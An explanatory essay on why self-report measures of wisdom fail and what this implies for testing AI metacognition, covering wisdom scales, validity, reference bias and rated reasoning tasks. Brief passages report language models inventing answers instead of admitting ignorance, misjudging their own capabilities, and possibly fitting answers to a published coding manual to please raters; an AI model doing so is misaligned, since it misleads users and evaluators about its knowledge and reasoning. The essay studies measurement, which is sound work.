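# Why self-report measures of wisdom fail, and what that implies for testing AI metacognition

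## What wisdom and metacognition mean, and how a test of them is checked

Psychologists use "wisdom" to mean sound judgment in complex situations, especially those where other people have a stake and nobody can look up the answer. Researchers began studying it empirically in the 1970s and have since measured it in three main ways. In a self-report measure, people rate or describe themselves, usually on a questionnaire. In a performance measure, people work on a set task, such as advising on a family crisis, and others score their responses. A situated measure is also a self-report, but people describe what they thought and did during one specific, recent event, such as a falling-out with a colleague.

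Someone who scores as wise on one self-report measure of wisdom should also score as wise on the others, but often does not. The reasons matter beyond psychology because researchers now ask AI models similar questions, such as how sure they are, whether they could be wrong, and why they answered as they did. The models' replies are self-reports too. To judge how far to trust them, we need to know what wisdom and metacognition mean and how psychologists check whether a test measures them.

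### Definitions of wisdom

Paul Baltes led the first comprehensive research programme on wisdom, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, defined wisdom as an "expert knowledge system concerning the fundamental pragmatics of life". On their account, this knowledge includes facts about life, know-how for dealing with its problems, and an awareness that circumstances differ, that people hold different values and that the future is uncertain.

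Monika Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, criticised the Berlin approach and put personality at the centre of wisdom. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022), a review of the field's main models, describes her three dimensions. The reflective dimension is a willingness to look at things from different perspectives, and the affective dimension is compassion for others. Even the cognitive dimension is a desire to understand life rather than a stock of knowledge about it. Michael Levenson and colleagues moved even further from the view of wisdom as expertise. They see its core as self-transcendence, which means that wise people depend less on outside definitions of who they are and feel connected to others, to other generations and to nature.

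These differences affect how researchers test wisdom. Those who think of it as expertise can test it much like any other expertise, by setting a problem and marking the answer. Compassion and inner peace are harder to test this way, and researchers who consider them central to wisdom have mostly asked people about themselves.

Definitions of wisdom overlap. *Defining and Assessing Wisdom* (Bangen, Meeks and Jeste, 2013) compared 24 of them and found five components in more than half: practical knowledge of life, concern for others, self-understanding, coping with uncertainty, and emotional balance. In the summer of 2019, a group of researchers called the Wisdom Task Force looked for common ground. Their work, which the psychologist Igor Grossmann discusses in the podcast episode *The Science of Wisdom*, produced a "common wisdom model". The model centres on a skill the group named perspectival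 metacognition. *Navigating the Unknown*, a newer review by Grossmann and Weststrate, defines this skill as the capacity to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, coordinate viewpoints, and keep track of uncertainty and change. The model also has a moral side: balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing truth, and caring about a shared humanity.

Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, agrees that perspectival metacognition with a moral grounding is at the core of wisdom, but thinks this account is incomplete. She calls it a "common-denominator model" because it keeps what most of the surveyed researchers agreed on and drops the rest, including empathy and the regulation of one's own emotions. She offers herself as a counterexample. After twenty years of studying wisdom, she could give an answer to a hypothetical problem that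 raters would probably score as wise, but she still has moments when she yells and slams doors, or would like to.

The objection looks sound. Emotional balance is one of the five components that Bangen and colleagues found in most definitions of wisdom. Glück also cites a 2010 survey by Dilip Jeste and colleagues, in which 30 experts rated how important 47 characteristics are to wisdom on a scale from 1 to 9. Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge scored highest, at 8.8, but empathy scored 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0. So a test of perspectival metacognition could be an excellent test of wise reasoning (how a person thinks through a hard problem) but an incomplete test of wisdom.

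### Metacognition

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to control it. The standard account comes from memory research. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person reads, calculates or remembers. The meta-level holds a running model of how that work is going. Through monitoring, the meta-level receives information about the object level, and through control it starts, changes or stops the work there. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

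*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat, 2007) uses the example of a student revising for an exam. The student reads a chapter, connects it with what they already know and tries to memorise it, while judging how well this is going. Deciding that they have not yet learned the third chapter is monitoring, and going back to reread it is control.

Monitoring can go badly wrong, and then control goes wrong with it. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students studied a list of items at their own pace. The instructions were to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting everything right on the coming test. The students then recalled 49% of the items. (Nelson and Narens leave open how far motivation, rather than misjudgment, explains this sort of result.)

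Nelson and Narens propose studying introspection the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts. Early astronomers, by contrast, assumed that a telescope gave them a true view of whatever they pointed it at. Nelson and Narens treat people as "imperfect measuring devices of their own internal processes", so a person's report about his or her own mind is data to be checked. A researcher can compare a student's "I know this" with the exam result to find out whether such reports are accurate, inflated, or inflated only for some kinds of material.

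That comparison needs an answer key, which many of life's problems lack. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, distinguishes two kinds of metacognition on this basis. Some metacognition, such as monitoring one's memory or checking one's reasoning, improves performance on well-structured tasks where it is clear what counts as accurate. Perspectival metacognition concerns problems on which several standpoints conflict and none is simply correct. One of the article's examples is Willa, whose children are arguing bitterly about money, and who persuades them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Proverbs will not settle such a case, since "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost". Willa has to work out which advice fits this quarrel, and notice if it stops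 fitting, for instance because one child is taking advantage of the other.

An examiner can't check Willa's confidence against the right answer, and can only judge how she arrived at her advice. That judgment depends on the examiner's own idea of good reasoning. This makes perspectival metacognition much harder to test than the student's kind. We also can't safely assume that someone who has the student's kind has the perspectival kind too. Nelson and Narens report that even within memory, people's judgments about how easy something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they can't currently recall are not highly correlated.

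### Checking a test

In psychology, a construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so showing that a test measures it takes several kinds of evidence. For example, an insurer that wants to know how safely its customers drive might send them a questionnaire with twenty statements, such as "I keep my distance from the car in front", and ask them to rate each from 1 to 5.

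The insurer would first check reliability, the consistency of the results. People who agree with one statement about careful driving should tend to agree with the others, and they should get about the same score a month later. If the insurer also has examiners ride along, two examiners who watch the same trip should give the same mark.

Validity is a different matter: whether the score reflects safe driving at all. It comes in several forms.

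- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Customers with high questionnaire scores should also get good marks from the examiners.
- **Discriminant validity** is evidence that the test is not picking up something else. If the customers who rate their driving highly also rate their cooking, honesty and looks highly, the questionnaire may be measuring how well people think of themselves, or how much they want to look good. Psychologists call the second problem social desirability bias.
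- **Criterion validity** is agreement with an outcome that matters in its own right. Here that would be the customers' crash records, either to date (concurrent validity) or over the next few years (predictive validity).

Reliability is by far the easiest of these to achieve. A reckless driver who sincerely believes he is careful will describe himself as careful on every question, and will do so again every month. His scores will be consistent, but an insurer that relied on them would underestimate his risk.

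A self-report measure of wisdom fails if it does not measure wisdom, even if its scores are reliable.

Published wisdom tests have been checked more often for internal consistency and convergent validity than for predictive or concurrent validity. Bangen and colleagues reviewed nine instruments and found that seven had figures for internal consistency, the agreement among a test's own items. These ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Eight had some evidence of convergent validity, and five had some evidence of discriminant validity. Only one had been checked for predictive validity, and only one for concurrent validity.

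The gap is understandable because wisdom has no agreed outcome to check a test against. Glück and Weststrate contrast it with firefighting, where a good performance brings the fire under control safely and efficiently, and researchers can work backwards from that to the skills involved. Glück remarks that recognising a wise solution to a truly complex problem would itself take a good deal of wisdom. The checks she uses instead include comparing a model of wisdom with what ordinary people and experts understand by the word, and testing whether scores relate to age and other variables as theory predicts. She concedes that this last check is partly circular, since the predictions come from the same ideas about wisdom that went into the test.

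Without a criterion, a lot rests on whether different measures of wisdom agree with one another. The usual index of agreement is the correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two sets of scores line up perfectly, and at 0 a person's score on one test is no guide to his or her score on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between people on one test that their scores on the other can account for:

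*r* = 0.25, so *r*² = 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

The remaining 94% comes from other things, including measurement error. If the two tests were unrelated, about 50 of every 100 people who scored in the top half on one would score in the top half on the other. A correlation of 0.25 raises that only to about 58, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

Even two tests of exactly the same construct won't correlate perfectly, because no test is perfectly reliable. If each has a reliability of 0.80, they would correlate at about 0.80. Glück and Weststrate report much lower correlations between wisdom measures, seldom above 0.30, which is 9% shared variance.

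### Why the question now concerns AI

Johnson and colleagues want AI to be wise, and they think metacognition is most of what it lacks. They say people handle intractable problems with two sorts of strategy. Object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, produce possible solutions. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by helping a person find the information a rule needs, choose between conflicting rules, and check that the outcome makes sense. Metacognitive strategies also include intellectual humility, which is recognising the limits and fallibility of one's own knowledge, and weighing different people's interests. Johnson and colleagues do not equate metacognition with wisdom, since most models of wisdom also include concern for others. But they call perspectival metacognition "the current weak link for wise AI", and argue that strengthening it would make AI systems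 more reliable in unfamiliar settings, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer.

Their evidence doesn't fully support the claim. They grant that language models have rudimentary metacognition and can, for example, sort mathematics problems by the procedure needed to solve them. But they also cite findings that models often invent an answer rather than indicate that they lack the information, and misjudge their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Those findings come from 2024 and 2025 studies of models older than today's. They are mainly about whether a model's output reflects the limits of its knowledge, and much less about how it handles a quarrel like the one in Willa's family.

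Whether or not this diagnosis is right, there has to be a way to check it. A developer who trains a model to be intellectually humble will want to know whether the training worked, and humble-sounding sentences from the model are poor evidence. Training usually rewards a model's outputs rather than the reasoning behind them, and Johnson and colleagues warn that, as a result, "an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". Most existing tests of AI metacognition concern calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right, which can be measured only on questions with known answers. For other problems, Johnson and colleagues would start from the dilemmas that psychologists already use to score wise reasoning in people, so any weakness in the human tests could carry over to the tests for AI.

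## Questionnaires that ask people how wise they are

Most wisdom questionnaires list statements about a person's character, feelings and habits, without using the word "wisdom", and people rate how well each statement fits them. Three are in common use. Glück, König and colleagues gave all three to 170 adults in the Austrian province of Carinthia for *How to measure wisdom* (2013).

### What the scales ask

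Jeffrey Dean Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40 statements, eight for each of five qualities. The qualities are difficult life experience ("I have overcome many painful events in my life"), handling emotions ("I can regulate my emotions when the situation calls for it"), reminiscence ("I often think about my personal past"), openness ("I like being around persons whose views are strongly different from mine") and humour ("I can chuckle at personal embarrassments"). People answer on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a higher average counts as more wisdom. Webster thinks people become wise by drawing lessons from hard experience, which is why many of the statements concern the past.

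Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 statements: 14 for the cognitive dimension, 12 for the reflective and 13 for the affective. Most are claims a wise person should reject, such as "Ignorance is bliss" or "People are either good or bad". Researchers reverse-score these, so on a five-point scale the strongest disagreement earns a 5 instead of a 1. Ardelt averages the items within each dimension and then averages the three results, so each dimension counts equally (*Measuring Wisdom and Its Relation to Character and Virtues*, conference paper, 2017).

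The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, by Levenson and colleagues, asks about inner peace ("My peace of mind is not easily upset") and a sense of connection ("I feel that my individual life is a part of a greater whole"). The original version asked people how they had changed over the past ten years. The version used in Austria asks about the present and has four answer options. Ten of its 35 statements concern alienation, and Glück and colleagues calculated the wisdom score from the other 25.

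All three scales are internally consistent. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index, was 0.90 for Webster's scale, 0.86 for Ardelt's and 0.83 for Levenson's in the Austrian sample. Ardelt's affective dimension, taken alone, had a lower alpha of 0.61.

Shorter options include a 12-item version of Ardelt's scale and the 20-item Brief Wisdom Screening Scale, which Glück and colleagues built from the items most typical of all three questionnaires. The San Diego Wisdom Scale has 24 items on six qualities, including decisiveness, insight and tolerance for other people's values. Its developers reported an alpha of 0.72. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, a trial of a mental-health app, reported 0.80 for the whole scale but only 0.45 for the prosocial behaviour part, which has items such as "I treat others the way I would like to be treated". The score for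 that part is hard to interpret because its items correlate so weakly.

### Wanting to look good

It is easy to see which answer to "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" is flattering. Psychologists distinguish two ways people give that answer when it isn't true of them. In impression management, they knowingly present themselves to others as better than they are, while in self-deception they sincerely believe the inflated version. Psychologists measure both with questionnaires, by counting how many times a person claims something good that is true of almost no one.

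Taylor, Bates and Webster (2011) gave such a questionnaire to 176 adults, most of them Australian, along with two of the wisdom scales. Glück and colleagues report that the Self-Assessed scale correlated at 0.26 with self-deception, and that the Three-Dimensional scale correlated at 0.20 with self-deception and 0.24 with impression management.

These correlations are small, equivalent to 4% to 7% of shared variance, but in the Austrian study the two wisdom scales also correlated with each other at only 0.26. Taylor and colleagues concluded that social desirability contaminated Ardelt's scale but not Webster's. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.26 correlation with social desirability unless only impression management counts as contamination. Ardelt found no link with social desirability when she first tested her scale, and *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate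 and Fournier, 2023) describes the findings as inconsistent across studies.

When Ardelt built her wisdom scale, her original pool of items included positive statements about thinking, such as "I always try to get to the core of a problem". She removed them because they attracted flattering answers, or because they correlated weakly or negatively with the other items. As a result, every item in the cognitive dimension describes a failing. The flattering answer is much less obvious for an item like "Ignorance is bliss", which many people regard as good sense.

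This helps, but a person can disagree with a foolish statement without holding the wise view. One of the reversed items is "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own". It would give full marks both to a wise person who disagrees because she has noticed her own part in her troubles and to someone who disagrees because he thinks nothing ever goes wrong for him.

In the Austrian data, Glück and colleagues found that the items of the affective dimension formed at least three groups. One contained reversed items about disliking people, another contained reversed items about not caring about their problems, and a third contained the three positively worded items. This suggests that rejecting callous statements differs in practice from compassion, because if the two were the same, the items should have formed a single group.

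Reversed items may also be harder to answer, since the respondent has to reject a negative statement. That could explain why scores on the cognitive dimension rose with inductive reasoning (*r* = 0.31) and fell with age (*r* = −0.39). A test of wisdom shouldn't depend on how well someone handles double negatives, though older people's scores may also be lower because they are less inclined to think deeply.

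### Not knowing oneself

People who aren't trying to impress anyone can still be wrong about themselves, especially when an item is about a skill. "I'm very curious about other religious and/or philosophical belief systems" is about an interest, and people usually know what interests them. But "It seems I have a talent for reading other people's emotions" is about a skill, and people who misread others will often miss the signs that they have done so. In *Measurement of Wisdom*, Sternberg and Glück (2022) therefore recommend self-report for attitudes and feelings more than for abilities.

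The wisdom scales mix the two freely. The item about a talent for reading emotions was among the three most typical of the 114 that Glück and colleagues analysed for their short scale. So a good opinion of one's own abilities is part of what the questionnaires have in common.

Other people can predict someone's behaviour about as well as that person can, and sometimes better. An article in The Psychologist describes a study of voting in which peers received five scant pieces of information about someone's view of a coming election. The peers' predictions of what that person would do correlated with the outcome at 0.48, compared with 0.51 for people's predictions about themselves. For behaviour that matters more, people who know someone well can make better predictions than the person concerned. For example, roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last better than the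 student does.

Uwe Redzanowski and Judith Glück compared people's assessments of their own wisdom with ratings by their peers. A short report in the newspaper Dawn (2014) gives the correlation as zero. At least one of the two groups must therefore have been poor at recognising wisdom, though the result doesn't show which.

To answer "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" accurately, even a person with good insight would have to recall a fair sample of the problems she has had, judge how she handled each, and average the results. Nobody does this in the few seconds an item gets. She is more likely to rely on her general idea of what sort of person she is, and perhaps one or two memorable occasions. A single rating also can't show that she is fair-minded at work but unreasonable with her sister. The original version of Levenson's inventory required two such summaries, one for the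 present and one for ten years earlier. The difficulty of summarizing is one reason some researchers ask about a single recent event instead. *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (Brienza, Kung and colleagues, 2018) reports that this approach also avoids the link with self-deception and impression management.

### Judging by different standards

Two people who behave the same way, and know how they behave, may honestly give themselves different ratings because they have different ideas of what counts as "often" or "good". Psychologists call this reference bias. The best evidence for it comes from research on self-regulation, the ability to set goals and work towards them. *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O'Brien et al., 2022) analysed data on 229,685 adolescents in three studies.

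Most of them were final-year students at 562 Mexican high schools. The students rated their own grit, meaning perseverance towards long-term goals. Because the survey reached the same schools in two successive years, the researchers could compare each year group with the next one at the same school, which rules out many differences between schools. Students with better grades rated themselves grittier, as one would expect. But when two students had equal grades, the one with higher-achieving schoolmates gave the lower self-rating. (The standardised coefficients were 0.43 for a student's own grades and −0.25 for those of schoolmates.)

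A study of 21,818 students in a large American school district tested whether students judge their own conscientiousness against the people they see working. If they do, only their classmates' grades should affect their self-ratings. Self-rated conscientiousness fell slightly as the grades of students who shared a class rose, and had no relation to the grades of students elsewhere in the school. When asked how long someone must have worked if they say they did "a lot of homework" on a weeknight, students with higher-achieving classmates named longer times.

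The third study followed 1,278 students from 15 charter schools to see who finished college within six years. Within a school, students who rated their self-control higher were more likely to graduate from college, with an odds ratio of 1.17 (1 would mean no link). But schools with higher average self-ratings had lower college graduation rates, with an odds ratio of 0.64.

Some of the students also took a behavioural test that didn't require them to decide what "hard-working" means. They could do easy subtraction problems, which they were told would help their mathematics, or play Tetris and watch videos. Their score was the number of problems they solved. Within a school, students with higher scores were more likely to graduate, and schools with higher average scores had higher graduation rates.

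Lira and colleagues are cautious about causal claims because they did not assign anyone to a school or class. Adolescents may also be unusually sensitive to their peers, and the study measured self-regulation, not wisdom. Still, I-statements about wisdom seem at least as vulnerable to the same bias. People have no agreed standard for how much compassion counts as "real compassion", and a hospice nurse and a bond trader may compare themselves with very different colleagues.

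The same bias could lower people's scores on a wisdom scale after a course that made them wiser by teaching them how much they overlook. Lira and colleagues describe a study in which people rated their interviewing skills before and after training. After the training, they also rated their initial skills again, and gave themselves lower ratings than they had the first time because the training had raised their standards. Improvement measured from these retrospective ratings fitted independent judges' ratings better than improvement measured from the original ones.

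Researchers can try to correct for this by having everyone rate the same fictional characters, then adjusting each person's self-rating for how harshly they rated the characters. This sometimes works, but it makes the questionnaire longer and harder to read, which removes some of the reason for using one.

### Do wise people rate themselves lower?

The errors described so far could affect a questionnaire about almost any good quality. Wisdom has a further problem because it includes intellectual humility. According to the humility paradox, humble people underrate their humility while arrogant people overrate theirs. If so, the same should happen with wisdom. A fool would readily agree that he sees all sides of a problem, while a wise person would hesitate because she knows how often she has been wrong.

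If wise people underrate themselves only a little, they will still score above average, and the scale will be imprecise but usable. The scale will rank people in the wrong order if wise people underrate themselves a lot, and a high score will then suggest less wisdom.

The Austrian study offers a test. Its organisers used newspapers and radio to ask the public to name particularly wise people, and did not let anyone nominate themselves. Of the 82 people named, 47 took part, along with 123 others from the general population. If the paradox were strong, the nominees should have scored lower. They scored higher on all three scales:

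| Scale | Highest possible score | Nominees' average | Other participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | 6 | 4.62 | 4.27 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 5 | 3.82 | 3.60 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | 4 | 3.35 | 3.07 |

The nominees were better educated and had larger vocabularies, but adjusting for this hardly changed the differences in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen nominee would score higher than a randomly chosen other participant about 65% of the time on Ardelt's scale, 69% on Webster's and 74% on Levenson's, compared with 50% if the two groups scored alike.

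Independent ratings are also evidence against a strong humility paradox. The researchers interviewed participants about a very difficult event and a serious conflict in their lives, and student coders rated 94 people's transcripts for wisdom. Scores on Webster's scale (0.26) and Levenson's scale (0.32) correlated with the ratings for the difficult event, and scores on Ardelt's scale (0.26) correlated with the ratings for the conflict. These correlations are weak, but a strong humility paradox would make them negative.

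The nominees may not have been especially wise. Glück and colleagues point out that some nominators knew their nominee much better than others did. People may also nominate those who seem sure of themselves and talk well about life, and such people would probably rate themselves highly whether or not they were wise. More importantly, the researchers' impression from the interviews was that few people in either group were impressively wise. The study may therefore have included hardly any very wise people, the group in which the paradox is supposed to be worst.

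There is little direct evidence that wiser people rate themselves lower. The closest is in *Looking Beyond Linear*, where Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf (2022) noticed that people with the highest scores on open-ended wisdom tests tended to place themselves slightly below the top of well-being scales. They suspect that such people use rating scales more modestly, but they had too few of them to check, and the scales measured happiness rather than wisdom. The zero correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings isn't evidence that wiser people rate themselves lower either. It fits the simpler explanation that people in general, wise or not, are poor judges of their own wisdom.

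So the strong version of the paradox looks wrong for the range of people who usually take these tests. A milder version could still be true, and would matter to anyone using a questionnaire to find the wisest person in a group. The nominees' scores overlap so much with everyone else's that many of the top scorers would be people nobody had called wise.

### The case for asking people

Ardelt, Webster and Levenson have a good reason for using questionnaires anyway. They think of wisdom as a matter of character, and asking people seems a reasonable way to find out whether they are compassionate or at peace with the past. Ardelt argues that tests of wisdom-related knowledge measure how much wise advice a person knows, but a book of proverbs can contain plenty of wise advice without being a wise person.

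Dong and colleagues make a related point by distinguishing typical from maximal performance. People try their best on a difficult problem set by a psychologist, while people answering a questionnaire describe what they are usually like. Similarly, almost everyone keeps to the speed limit during a driving test, and only the driver knows what happens on an empty road at night. Self-reports therefore contain information that is hard to get elsewhere, though drivers who speed at night may not admit it, even to themselves.

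The scales also give stable results. When people took Ardelt's scale twice, ten months apart, their scores correlated at 0.85. We would expect this stability whether the scale measured people's character or their settled but mistaken opinions of themselves, so it can't show which one the scale measures.

Defenders of the questionnaires rely most on evidence about well-being. Ardelt regards equanimity in hardship as a mark of wisdom, so wise people should be more content. In her 2003 study, scores on her scale correlated at 0.45 with general well-being, 0.61 with purpose in life and −0.59 with symptoms of depression. These correlations are high for personality research. Many other studies have found links in the same direction for all three scales.

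But the well-being scores also come from questionnaires, so part of the link may be overlap in content. "My peace of mind is not easily upset" is an item on Levenson's wisdom inventory, but someone who agrees with it could just as well be describing how happy she is. People who think well of themselves also tend to give favourable answers to any question about themselves. Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf say that in their experience, self-report scales of positive qualities almost always correlate, because each reflects how positive a person's self-image is.

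In one study, 155 Austrian adults completed three measures of well-being and four of wisdom. Two of the wisdom measures were Ardelt's and Levenson's questionnaires. For the other two, people thought aloud about a life problem or talked about a hard time in their own lives, and trained raters scored the transcripts. Correlations between the questionnaires' total scores and well-being ranged from 0.25 to 0.61. For the rated measures, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.16, and none was statistically significant.

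Across all the parts of the four measures, the format (questionnaire or rated test) strongly predicted the size of the correlation with well-being, but whether a part concerned thinking or character made no significant difference. The interview about hard times was scored largely for qualities such as empathy, openness and handling emotions, yet its scores were no more strongly correlated with well-being than those from the test of thinking. This is evidence against the explanation that the questionnaires measure character, the rated tests measure thinking, and only character makes people happy.

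That makes most of the link look circular, but Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf still think part of it is real. Many people in their study were happy without being wise, but on the two rated measures, nobody was both very wise and unhappy. This pattern can produce a correlation near zero even if wisdom brings contentment, because people can be content for many other reasons.

They may be right, but the data are weak evidence. Few participants scored high on the rated measures and few reported low well-being, so we would expect hardly anyone to do both, even if wisdom and happiness were unrelated. On one part of the interview, a single person with a high score and very low well-being was enough to eliminate the pattern for two of the three well-being measures.

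The nominees and the interview ratings are better evidence for the questionnaires than well-being is, because both rely on the judgement of someone other than the respondent. They suggest that the scales pick up a little of what other people recognise as wisdom. Webster (2019), in *Self-Report Wisdom Measures*, expects little more of the scales, counting social desirability among their difficulties and tentatively proposing to make them one part of a "wisdom battery" that would also examine how people think, what they produce and the surroundings they act in.

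## Tasks that score how people reason about hard problems

Psychologists can test wisdom by giving people a hard problem and having someone else score the answer, rather than relying on people's opinions of their own wisdom. The oldest established test of this kind is the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, which Baltes and his colleagues developed from their view of wisdom as expert knowledge about life.

### The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm

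After some practice tasks, an interviewer describes a difficult situation in a sentence or two and asks what a person could consider and do. The life-review problem is about people who look back over their lives and realise they haven't achieved what they once wanted to. Other problems are about a friend who phones to say he has decided to kill himself, and a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately.

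The participant thinks aloud, with no list of options to choose from, and someone transcribes the recording. For the 2013 Austrian study, Glück and colleagues trained ten students as raters, two for each of five criteria. Each rater scored how closely every transcript matched an ideal response on one criterion, from 1 (very little correspondence) to 7 (very strong). A person's wisdom score is the average across the criteria.

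Suppose a participant answers the life-review problem like this:

> I suppose it depends who it is. At thirty you can still go back to college or change jobs. At seventy you'd probably have to make your peace with it. I'd write down everything I had wanted, and cross off whatever I don't want any more. My uncle was set on being a pilot and ended up running a garage, and he was happy enough. You can't have everything. But people shouldn't give up on their dreams too easily either.

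A trained rater might score this invented answer as follows. The last column gives the averages for the 155 adults in Glück and colleagues' study of wisdom and well-being.

| Criterion | What raters look for | Invented answer | Average in the well-being study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, relationships and how lives develop | 3 | 2.92 |
| Procedural knowledge | Ways of dealing with life's problems | 3 | 1.80 |
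| Life-span contextualism | Awareness that age and circumstances change the problem | 4 | 2.69 |
| Value relativism | Acceptance that people have different values and priorities | 2 | 1.66 |
| Uncertainty | Recognising how unpredictable life is, and dealing with it | 2 | 2.59 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 2.33 |

The answer is strongest on context because it distinguishes the options of a thirty-year-old from those of a seventy-year-old, though it leaves out money, health and family. Writing a list is a usable method, but the speaker doesn't explain how to choose among the ambitions that remain on it. The uncle shows some knowledge of how people adjust to disappointment. On values, the speaker offers two conflicting maxims and doesn't consider that people might disagree about what counts as a wasted life.

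The answer scores low for uncertainty even though it includes "I suppose" and "probably", because these are only habits of speech. In the idealised example that Glück and colleagues give for this criterion, the speaker admits after a long answer that she has no idea how her suggestions would work out, because lives differ so much and it is hard to advise even people one knows well. Raters have to distinguish that sort of doubt from mere hedging.

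Small changes in wording can affect scores. In *Measuring Wisdom*, Glück (2017) recommends stressing that the question is what one *could* do, not what one *should* do. People who have some experience with suicide sometimes answer the phone-call problem by focusing on how to keep the caller alive. They get low scores because they don't discuss differences in circumstances and values, though a friend in danger might well prefer their answer.

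### Tests about one's own life and about social conflicts

The Berlin problems are about fictitious people, but Charlotte Mickler and Ursula Staudinger developed the Bremen Wisdom Paradigm to measure what people understand about themselves. Interviewers ask participants to think about what they are like as a friend, including how they typically behave, how they deal with difficult situations, what their strengths and weaknesses are, and why they act as they do.

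Raters again use five criteria, which parallel the Berlin ones: rich self-knowledge, ways of growing and regulating oneself, awareness of how one's relationships and surroundings shape one, self-criticism balanced with self-esteem, and tolerance of ambiguity. Participants describe themselves, as they would on a questionnaire, but raters set the scores. A woman would get little credit for calling herself a loyal friend, and more for explaining when she has let friends down and what she now does differently.

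In Grossmann's method, participants read about a personal dispute or a clash between groups in society, and discuss how it might unfold and why. In some studies they reflect on a conflict of their own. Raters then code the responses for intellectual humility, attention to other people's perspectives, efforts to integrate those perspectives or find a compromise, and recognition of uncertainty and change. Raters assess whether participants allow for more than one outcome, but don't score their predictions for accuracy, which would be impossible for an invented conflict.

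Grossmann's criteria leave out the two kinds of knowledge that the Berlin raters score, so they measure something close to perspectival metacognition. Of the three methods, his comes closest to testing wise reasoning itself and is the easiest to use with other respondents, including AI models.

### How well raters agree

In the Austrian study, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.72 for procedural knowledge, 0.68 for factual knowledge, 0.61 for value relativism, 0.53 for uncertainty and 0.47 for life-span contextualism. Raters agreed most about what a person knew, and less about the criteria most related to perspectival metacognition.

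Some of the disagreement may come from the raters. Earlier studies had reported higher agreement, and Glück and colleagues suspect that even well-trained students make worse raters than middle-aged academics. In *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, which scored answers by both the Berlin criteria and a set of Chinese ones, student raters did not agree acceptably about "spirituality of disengagement", one of the Chinese criteria. Two replacements, a 35-year-old psychology professor and a 33-year-old editor, agreed well. If raters need a certain maturity to recognise a wise answer, scores will depend partly on who does the rating.

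The ten Austrian ratings had an alpha of 0.85, about as high as the questionnaires achieved. But all ten were ratings of the same answer to the same problem, so their consistency is better evidence about that answer than about how well the person reasons in general. A high alpha also doesn't show what the raters were responding to, since they would also agree if an articulate answer impressed all of them.

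How wisely people reason seems to vary from one problem to the next. Glück describes interviews in which participants talked about difficult events in their lives, and raters scored each account for wisdom. The scores for two accounts by the same person correlated at only about 0.30. The entry *Intellectual Humility* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that a person's humility can vary more between situations than average humility varies between people.

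A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, shows how much it would help to use more problems. If the scores on any two problems correlate at 0.30, the reliability of the average over *k* problems is

*k* × 0.30 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.30).

If one problem has a reliability of 0.30, three problems, the most that researchers usually set, would have a reliability of 0.56, and it would take ten to get above 0.80. The 0.30 comes from people's accounts of their own lives, and answers to the Berlin problems may be more stable. A study that sets only one problem can't show whether they are.

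### What the tasks avoid

The Berlin test scores people on what they say about a problem, without asking them to judge how wise they are, so an inflated opinion of themselves doesn't count directly toward their score. They don't know the five criteria, or even that the test is about wisdom. Most of the Austrian participants scored in the lower half of the Berlin scale, but most placed themselves in the upper half on the questionnaires.

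Trying to sound wise may not help much either. According to Glück and colleagues, Glück and Baltes (2006) found that telling participants to give a wise response lowered some of their scores. If these participants had known what a wise answer looked like and had only been holding back, the instruction should have raised their scores. Perhaps some of them took wisdom to mean firm, quotable advice, which scores low on the criteria of value relativism and uncertainty.

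This protection works only while respondents don't know the criteria. The University of Waterloo's *Wisdom Measures* page offers Grossmann's coding manual for download. Researchers need the manual to repeat his studies, but anyone who has read it can fit their answers to the raters' criteria, and so can any language model trained on it.

In the Austrian study, the Berlin test was no better than any of the three questionnaires at picking out the people whom others considered wise, even though it avoids self-flattery. These nominees averaged 3.17 on the test and the comparison group 2.62, which gives a randomly chosen nominee about a 65% chance of having the higher score. Unlike the questionnaire results, the Berlin result weakened after adjustment for education and vocabulary, to just short of statistical significance. This is only weak evidence against the Berlin test, given the doubts about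 how wise the nominees were.

### Knowing what is wise and doing it

Ardelt criticized the Berlin test on the grounds that someone can know plenty of proverbs without being wise. She thinks such knowledge becomes wisdom only when people have learned its truth from their own experience and act on it. An intelligent person could therefore talk wisely about a stranger's problem but handle the same problem badly in their own life.

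Defenders of the test can point out that proverbs earn few marks. The two in the invented answer above lower its score for value relativism. Low average scores also suggest that the knowledge the raters want is uncommon. As for character, Baltes and his colleagues didn't regard wisdom as purely cognitive, but they considered competence its core and thought a test should concentrate on it.

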